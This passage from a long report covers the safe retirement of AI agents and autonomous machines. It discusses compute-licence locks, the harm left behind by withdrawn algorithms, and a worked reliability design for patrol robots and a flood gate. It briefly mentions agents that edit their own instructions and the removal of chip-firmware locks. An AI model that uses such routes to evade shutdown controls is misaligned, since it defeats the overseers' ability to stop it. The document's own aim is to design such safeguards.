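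The best argument for these licences is that they work with any software the chip runs, including a hosted model, a downloaded copy or an agent that has edited its own instructions. A stolen chip loses most of its value once the thief can't renew its licence. If the owner disappears, the chip stops when the allowance runs out, without anyone having to find the machine.

However, a licence that limits computing can last a long time if the agent rarely uses the chip. A licence for 30 days of continuous work would last 900 days, almost two and a half years, if the agent woke every 30 minutes and used the chip for one minute. The regulator could add an expiry date, but the chip would then need a clock that keeps working for decades. An old agent may also run on an ordinary computer whose chip has no such lock.

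The lock is also vulnerable to tampering. The 2024 design puts the check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, so that regulators could add it to chips already sold, ideally within a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that well-resourced groups might tamper with such firmware. If they removed the check, the chip would run without limit, because the lock is an active mechanism. The 2024 design tries to prevent this by verifying the firmware when the chip starts, and the proposal also suggests comparing the chip's internal clocks for signs of interference. Neither measure helps if a thief steals the regulator's secret key and signs new licences.

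The regulator could also misuse the licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls them a "pause button" that would let governments or an international body halt large AI projects after the chips were in use. A government that held the key could refuse licences to a rival country or a newspaper that criticised it. If the regulator closed or lost the key, chips in hospitals would stop along with those in abandoned machines. Requiring several independent bodies to sign each licence would make abuse harder but would also create more ways for a renewal to fail.

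For abandoned agents, these licences seem less useful than a lease on credentials. The licences would control the computing power of a large data centre, but an agent that places one order a day can do harm with very little computing power. They make more sense as a backup safeguard on expensive chips whose owners already have to deal with a regulator.

### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Even if a system stops on time, its past decisions can still affect people. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes six things that can remain in an organisation: public distrust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost staff skills, false labels in records, routines built around the system, and unrepaired harm to particular people.

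The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is Frimpong's strongest example. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag applications for possible fraud. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Families went bankrupt, and youth-protection services took children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases.

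Stopping the algorithm did not cancel these debts or reunite the families. The government resigned in January 2021, and according to reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The inquiry also condemned the authority's conduct, so the algorithm was not responsible for all the harm. But the case shows that victims may need help for years after a system has stopped.

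Frimpong is more cautious about a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool learned from past hiring to give lower scores to applications containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. Some of its bias may have survived in how recruiters judged applicants, but Frimpong says this is an inference, because nobody has published an independent account of what happened afterwards. Neither example shows false labels staying in an organisation's records. That effect is plausible, and it would matter for old machines because a new system could learn to repeat its predecessor's mistakes.

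Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. The organisation would save the system's decisions, look for false labels in its records, check whether staff can still do the work, keep a way for people to appeal and name somebody responsible for any remaining harm. Frimpong concedes that an organisation following the checklist would be collecting evidence against itself. The checklist is therefore likely to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to organisations that report their failures honestly.

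The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers broader, voluntary guidance, and Barrett and colleagues list the parts most relevant to general-purpose models. Under NIST's framework, organisations should decide in advance who can deactivate a system, and how, if it doesn't perform or produce results as intended. The accompanying advice is to decommission any system, including one from an outside supplier, whose risks exceed what the organisation accepts. Under NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, organisations should also regularly review their criteria for deactivation and plan how to tell people why a system is being deactivated, what the alternatives are and whom to contact. This also applies to open-source models, although downloaded copies can keep running after the notice.

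An abandoned agent might not meet any performance-based criterion for deactivation. The shops' agent could order the right goods every morning for years while nobody supervised it and its access to the company's accounts stayed open. An organisation can address this by treating the loss of a named owner as a reason for deactivation, even if the system still works.

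## A worked design for thirty years without support

A company can deactivate an ordering agent that has lost its named owner, but a machine that keeps a river out of a town has to keep running. This section uses two imaginary machines, one that can safely stop and one that can't, to put numbers on the design choices. Their prices, failure rates and deadlines are assumptions except where a source is named.

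One is a fleet of 10,000 solar-powered robots that patrol warehouses and solar farms. Each weighs 60 kilograms, drives at walking pace and has an arm for closing and locking gates. A start-up makes and runs them. The other is the controller of a flood gate owned by a town's public water board. The gate is where a stream passes through the town's flood wall on its way to a river. It usually stays open so that the stream can drain, but about twice a year the river rises above the stream and the gate has to close.

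### Safe states and operating limits

A robot is in its safe state when it is parked at its charging dock with its motors and solar panels disconnected. The panels are disconnected because sunlight could otherwise restart the robot years later, as it restarted the satellite AMSAT-OSCAR 7. The robot should drive to the dock before its power is cut, because it could block a fire exit if it shut down elsewhere. If it can't reach the dock, it stops where it is, and a hand lever releases the brakes so that two people can roll it away.

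The flood gate has no safe position. If it stays open, the river flows into the town, and if it stays closed, the stream backs up behind the wall. A stream carrying two cubic metres a second would fill 70,000 cubic metres of low ground there in less than ten hours.

The fallback is a steel flap, hinged at the top, over the river end of the opening. The stream pushes it open and a rising river pushes it shut, so it needs neither power nor a decision. A hanging flap slows the stream and catches branches, so an electromagnet normally holds it up. If the power fails or the controller stops signalling, the magnet releases the flap and it drops. This is the safe state, which protects the town less well than the powered gate but does not leave it unprotected. The wall also has slots into which two people can lower wooden beams by hand.

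The robots may work only inside their sites and between −10 and 40 °C. A buried wire around each site carries a weak signal, and a circuit separate from the driving software lets the motors run only while it detects that signal. This is more dependable than relying on a learned model to stop on unfamiliar ground. However, every power cut at a site also stops the patrols there, which customers will dislike.

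The gate controller may close the gate up to six hours early if it forecasts a flood. It may not keep the gate closed while the stream is higher than the river, and two floats connected to a switch enforce this limit without software.

### Which powers go first

Each machine has a lease. A robot's lease lasts 30 days, and the start-up renews it with a signed message. The gate's lease lasts 90 days, and an engineer renews it by turning a key in the gatehouse during a quarterly inspection. The table counts days since the last renewal.

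| Power | Patrol robot | Flood gate |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Day 25: the arm goes limp | Kept until the motor fails |
| Movement | Day 30: the robot parks at its dock | Kept until the motor fails |
| Network access | Day 60: the radio turns off | Day 90: remote commands stop working |
| Learning | Day 25: the model freezes | Day 90: a fixed river level replaces the forecast |
| All action | Day 120: the panels disconnect | Never, because the flap takes over |

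The robot shuts down in stages, and as with a satellite, the steps that are easy to undo come first. It loses the use of its arm first because the arm could lock somebody in. It stops learning on the same day, since there may be nobody left to test what it learns. Its radio stays on for a month after it parks so that it can report its position and receive a late renewal, which would restore everything. It accepts no other message. After day 60 a technician has to come with a key, and after day 120 the technician also has to reconnect the panels.

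When its lease lapses, the gate loses its more complicated functions and keeps the simple ones. This prevents an attacker from opening it over the internet and an outdated forecast from keeping it open during a flood. However, the gate also closes later than it would with a good forecast.

### A switch that nobody tests

Each robot has a relay that cuts the current to its motors when the lease lapses. Suppose the relay's contacts have a one-in-a-million chance each hour of welding together, which would leave it unable to cut the current. Nobody would notice, because the robot would keep driving normally.

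If λ is the failure rate per hour, a relay's chance of surviving *T* hours is (1 − λ)ᵀ, or very nearly e^(−λ*T*), so its chance of having failed is about 1 − e^(−λ*T*). Thirty years is 262,800 hours, which makes λ*T* about 0.263 and the chance of failure about 23%. If the start-up disappeared in the thirtieth year, about 2,300 of the 10,000 relays would not work.

Industry uses proof tests to find hidden failures. Both IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants such as refineries, rely on them. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, quote the definition: a periodic test that finds dangerous hidden failures so that a repair can restore the system to "as new", or as close to that as is practical. A fault that appears between two tests stays hidden for half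 the interval on average, so the average chance that the relay is out of action is about λ*T*/2, where *T* is now the time between tests. For a yearly test, that is 8,760 hours divided by two million, or 0.44%.

The standards define four levels for safety functions that rarely have to act. Level 1 requires an average failure probability below 10%, and level 2 below 1%. With yearly tests, the relay is within the range for level 2. Without tests, its average over the 30 years is about 12%, too high even for level 1.

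An unsupported robot has to test itself. Every night at the dock, it could open the relay and try to turn its wheels slightly. If they turn, the relay has failed. A refinery would then repair the relay, but the robot can use a second switch to retire itself, so the test is useful even if no technician ever comes. Self-testing helps the gate much less, because the gate can drop the flap and light a warning lamp, but its motor stays broken until somebody sees the lamp.

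No test finds every failure. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives the example of parts that testing would destroy, such as the canisters of powder that suppress explosions. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021) gives a formula for a test that finds only a share *c* of the dangerous failures. The average probability of failure on demand becomes *c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L*/2, where *L* is the whole lifetime. If the yearly test finds 90% of failures, the average over 30 years rises from 0.44% to 1.7%. A more thorough test would help more than a more frequent one, because most of that 1.7% comes from failures the test can't find. Testing every night instead of every year only lowers the average to 1.3%.

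These formulas assume that an old relay is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, but makers of safety equipment don't promise this for 30 years. Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS Safety Data* limits its figures for a safety controller to 20 years, after which the owner should replace the controller. Pepperl+Fuchs estimates a useful life of 8 to 12 years for one of its monitoring devices. The manual for another product, *Functional Safety HiD282, HiD284* (2021), calls the calculation "meaningless" beyond the useful lifetime, because failures become much more likely. If the relay's failure rate rose fivefold after year 12, the chance of failure by year 30 would be 59% instead of 23%.

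Testing the gate has its own risk. *Folsom Dam (California, 1995)* describes an operator who was raising a spillway gate when it began to vibrate and swung completely open within seconds. The lake lost nearly 40% of its water before anyone could repair the gate. That gate failed in ordinary operation, but a test puts the same load on the same parts. The water board should therefore test its gate in the dry season, when a jammed gate does little harm.

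### Two safeguards with one weakness

Suppose the powered gate fails to close in 1% of floods and the flap fails in 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1% of floods (0.01 × 0.1). But a tree trunk stuck in the opening would block both. If this happens in 1% of floods, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%.

Two floods a year add up to 60 in 30 years. The chance that the river gets through at least once is 6% if the failures are independent and 48% with the tree trunk. A better motor would hardly reduce the second figure. Putting the slots for the beams at the other end of the opening would reduce it a great deal, and so would installing steel bars upstream to catch the trunks, although somebody would have to clear the bars.

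The 0.1% is about what the Dutch government requires of the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam, which may fail once in 1,000 closures according to *Failure Analysis of the Hydraulic Drive System in a Storm Surge Barrier* (2001). To meet that limit, the hydraulic drive and its controls must fail less than once in a million operations. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a recent thesis from Delft, examines concerns that the official calculation leaves out some events. Overlooking a single tree trunk can make a calculation wrong by a factor of ten, so these concerns deserve an answer even if every number in the calculation is correct. The barrier closes automatically, but it also has a team on hand to intervene whenever a flood is expected, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*.

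Engineers often use a number called beta for the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its neighbours. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimated beta from some 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. It suggested values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had used 5 to 7%, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions for duplicated equipment may have been too optimistic. Rockwell Automation uses 2% for its controllers. That may be right for electronics in a clean cabinet, but a robot's relays operate outdoors, in conditions more like those of the valves.

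A second relay in each robot adds much less protection if β is high. If yearly tests find every failure, the average chance that both relays have failed is roughly (1 − β)²(λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2. The first term covers two separate failures, and the second covers a single failure that disables both relays.

| Design | Average chance of no working relay | Robots out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 0.44% | 44 |
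| Two relays, nothing shared | 0.003% | 0.3 |
| Two relays, beta 2% | 0.011% | 1 |
| Two relays, beta 15% | 0.068% | 7 |

If the two relays failed independently, the second would make the robot about 170 times safer. With a beta of 15%, it makes the robot six or seven times safer, which is still worth the price of a relay.

A different kind of safeguard would share fewer causes of failure with the relay. Each robot could carry a sealed cell that it cannot recharge, and a transistor in the motor circuit could conduct only while the cell supplies it. A 13 amp-hour cell that supplies one milliamp lasts about 18 months. A technician would replace it at the yearly service, so a robot that nobody services would stop within that time, even if its relay has welded shut and somebody is forging its renewals. The service visits are the main expense, at a million dollars a year if each costs $100. The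 best argument against the cell is that an owner who wants to keep an abandoned robot can buy a new cell, so this safeguard only stops robots that people have forgotten.

A regulator who asks only for the average number of failures also can't tell how they are distributed. Water might get into 1% of the 10,000 robots and disable both of their safeguards, or there might be a 1% chance of a software mistake that disables both safeguards in every robot. Either way, the expected number of robots with neither safeguard is 100. But a crew would have to collect about 100 robots after the water damage, whereas the software mistake brings a small chance of having to collect all 10,000.

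### How long a lease should last

A short lease limits how long the robots run after the start-up disappears, but it gives renewals more chances to arrive late and stop a healthy robot. The danger from robots left running can be counted in robot-years, like the mine-years that the United States proposed for landmines. If the start-up disappears at a random moment, each robot has half a lease left on average. Suppose also that one renewal in 1,000 arrives too late.

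| Lease | Unattended robot-years after a disappearance | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 | 3,650 |
| 7 days | 96 | 521 |
| 30 days | 411 | 122 |
| 90 days | 1,233 | 41 |
| 1 year | 5,000 | 10 |

To choose between these, a designer has to estimate what each kind of harm costs. Let *a* be the yearly chance that the start-up disappears, *u* the expected damage from one unattended robot-year, *p* the share of renewals that come too late and *f* the cost of a false stop. For a lease of *L* years, the yearly cost per robot is *auL*/2 + *pf*/*L*, which is lowest when *L* = √(2*pf*/*au*). With a 5% chance of disappearance, $2,000 of damage per unattended robot-year, one late renewal in 1,000 and $300 for each false stop, the best lease is about 28 days.

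The $2,000 is the least reliable of these numbers, since nobody has records of the harm unattended patrol robots do to people. An error in it has a reduced effect on the best lease length, which varies with the inverse square root of the damage. If the true damage were four times as high, the best lease would be half as long, or two weeks.

Effort is better spent on reducing the number of robots that ignore the lapse than on shortening the lease further. If 1% of the robots ignored the lapse and ran for another 30 years, they would add 3,000 robot-years, about seven times as many as the whole fleet adds under a 30-day lease. Cutting the lease from 30 days to seven would prevent about 315 robot-years, while halving the number of robots that ignore the lapse would prevent 1,500.

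The robots can also avoid most false stops by renewing early. If each one requests a renewal every night from day 20, an outage of up to five days at the start-up has no effect, and one of up to ten days disables only some arms. The drawback is that a robot has 20 days left on average when the start-up disappears, instead of 15, which raises the total from 411 to 548 robot-years. The trade-off seems worthwhile because late renewals usually share a cause, such as a broken server that delays them all.

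The gate's renewal period needs a different calculation. A false lapse does little harm because flood protection continues, but every renewal takes an engineer's time. A ninety-day period fits the inspections that the water board would carry out anyway.

### Staggered expiry

If the start-up activated all 10,000 robots on the same day, their leases would run out together. A warehouse that relied on 20 of them would lose every patrol in one night. The start-up should therefore spread the renewal dates evenly, both across the fleet and within each site.

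Robots that renew a 30-day lease on day 20 begin to park ten days after the start-up disappears, and about 500 park each day for the next 20 days. The warehouse loses roughly one robot a day, so its manager has time to hire guards and find out what has happened, and a recovery crew can plan its work.

Suppose the start-up survives but its renewal server is down for 12 days. With staggered dates, about 1,000 robots park. With a single date, there is a 10% chance that all of them park and a 90% chance that none do. Staggering leaves the average number of false stops unchanged, but it makes a total stop, like the one the Boeing 787 risked, much less likely, which is what matters to anyone who depends on the robots.

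Staggering the renewals does not prevent failures whose cause has a fixed date. If the key that signs the renewals expires on 1 March, every renewal after that date fails, whatever the robot's place in the queue. Having the robots accept either of two keys with different expiry dates would remove this fault, but it would also give a thief a second key to steal.

A water board with several gates along one river should stagger its inspections for the same reason. If an engineer is ill for a month, only one gate loses its forecast.

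### How long to count on people

Any design for 30 years assumes something about how long somebody will be there to help. Nuclear waste regulators had to write their assumption down. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982) allow low-level waste disposal only on federal or state land. The landowner must then control access and monitor the site, but the safety case may not rely on this for more than 100 years. The Code's *Assurance requirements* cover spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own rules. They similarly do not allow the safety case to rely on active control after 100 years, although they call for the control to last as long as practicable.

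Regulators used the limit to decide how to bury each kind of waste. Waste that decays to an acceptable level within 100 years needs no special protection against people who dig into it by accident. More dangerous waste has to go deeper or under a barrier that should last 500 years. Regulators can give credit for warning signs and records for longer than for guards, but *Passive institutional controls*, a rule for one type of repository, limits that credit to no more than several hundred years. The details may change, because NRC (2026) proposed a major update of its low-level waste rules in June, and its February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), gave December as the planned completion date.

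A hundred years is a limit for governments and would be far too long for a start-up. If a company has a 5% chance of closing each year, it has a 77% chance of surviving five years, 60% for ten and 21% for thirty. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the company would still be there to help could count on it for only one year. Even Neato's owner, a larger company than most start-ups, ended support earlier than it had promised. After the first year, the robots should therefore be able to become safe without help from their maker.

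The water board deserves more credit, because another public body would probably take over its duties if it closed. Thirty years is well within the nuclear limit. But the credit should cover only the time between floods, because help may arrive too late during one, as it did at Tous Dam. The flap has to get through the storm by itself, and people can clear the branches afterwards.

Money held by a third party can extend the credit for a company. The nuclear rules require the operator of a disposal site to provide a surety, such as a bond or a trust fund, that would pay an independent contractor to close the site. The rules don't accept self-insurance, because a promise backed by the operator's own assets adds nothing to the operator's existing duty. A surety can run for a fixed period, such as five years, but it must renew automatically unless its issuer gives 90 days' notice. The operator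 then has 30 days to find a replacement. If it doesn't, the site's owner collects the money before the surety expires, without having to prove default.

This works like a lease that pays out when it lapses, and it would suit the robots well. If collecting one robot costs $400, the surety for the fleet is $4 million. At 2% a year, it would cost the start-up $80,000 annually, or $8 per robot. The strongest objection is that an issuer charges the most, or refuses, when the company is weak, so the scheme could bankrupt a start-up that might have recovered. But the money would then be collected while the company still existed and could say where the robots were.

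### Evidence before deployment

Before the start-up sells its 10,000 robots, a regulator could ask to see old ones stop. No old robots exist yet, and a large trial of new ones can't replace that test. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that running 10,000 devices for a year with ten failures gives a good estimate of the failure rate, but only while no device exceeds its rated lifetime. Such a trial collects more than 80 million hours of operation, all from devices no more than a year old.

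The start-up can age the hardware artificially. By a common rule of thumb, chemical ageing doubles in speed with every 10 °C, so parts at 60 °C age 16 times as fast as parts at 20 °C and reach 30 years in about 23 months. Baking 300 complete shutdown assemblies at $500 each would cost $150,000, plus the ovens and a delay of almost two years. If all 300 worked, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 assemblies and $1.5 million. Heat reproduces only some kinds of ageing, and it leaves out dust, wasps' nests and ice. A trial that never strains the backup can also miss its faults, as Norway's trial of the M85 did on hard ground. The start-up could add salt spray, vibration and freezing, but it would still be testing only for the hazards its engineers think of.

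To test the robots without a network, the start-up would stop renewing the leases of 100 robots at ten working sites and leave them alone for 130 days. Inspectors would check that each robot lost its arm, parked, fell silent and disconnected its panels on the right day, and that it stayed off when the sun came up. The sites would need human guards for the 100 days after the robots parked, which would cost $300,000 at $300 a day per site. The main objection is that a planned disconnection is cleaner than a real collapse. A bankrupt company's server may go on renewing leases for months because a credit card still pays for it, or a stranger may buy the company's expired web address and answer the robots. The inspectors should therefore also try false renewals, old renewals and a server that answers everyone. If the company can renew leases without a person approving them, its renewal process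 has a fault that the robots cannot correct.

The water board could switch off its controller for a wet season and leave the flap down, with engineers standing by to close the gate by hand. But one season brings about two floods, and the board would need 30 floods without a failure, or 15 years, to show from experience alone that the flap fails in less than 10% of them. It would learn more by releasing water against the flap on purpose and throwing branches in front of it, and by asking other towns how often their flaps have jammed. Both are cheap, but neither would reveal much about a hinge that has been rusting for 25 years, so the board should fit the oldest hinge it can find and repeat the test.

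Only field recovery shows what has happened to machines in use. The regulator could let the start-up sell 500 robots, and permit more only after inspectors had collected a random sample of old ones and tested them before anyone cleaned or repaired them. Collecting a sample of 300 from the full fleet at $400 each would cost $120,000. Records from normal service help too. Green and Bell work through an example of 750 devices that had 14 dangerous failures over ten years, a rate of about 0.2 per million hours. At the rate assumed for the robots' relay, the same number of devices would have had about 66 in that time, so records on this scale could expose a bad assumption.

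The strongest objection to field recovery is that it comes too late. When the oldest robot is eight, nobody has evidence about year 25, and by then thousands more may be in use. The sample also has to stay random, because the easiest robots to find are those somebody has looked after. If inspectors look for 300, find 280 and see all of them shut down correctly, the start-up may report no failures. But the 20 missing robots are the ones most likely to be running with nobody in charge, and if none of them would shut down correctly, the sample's true failure rate is 6.7%.
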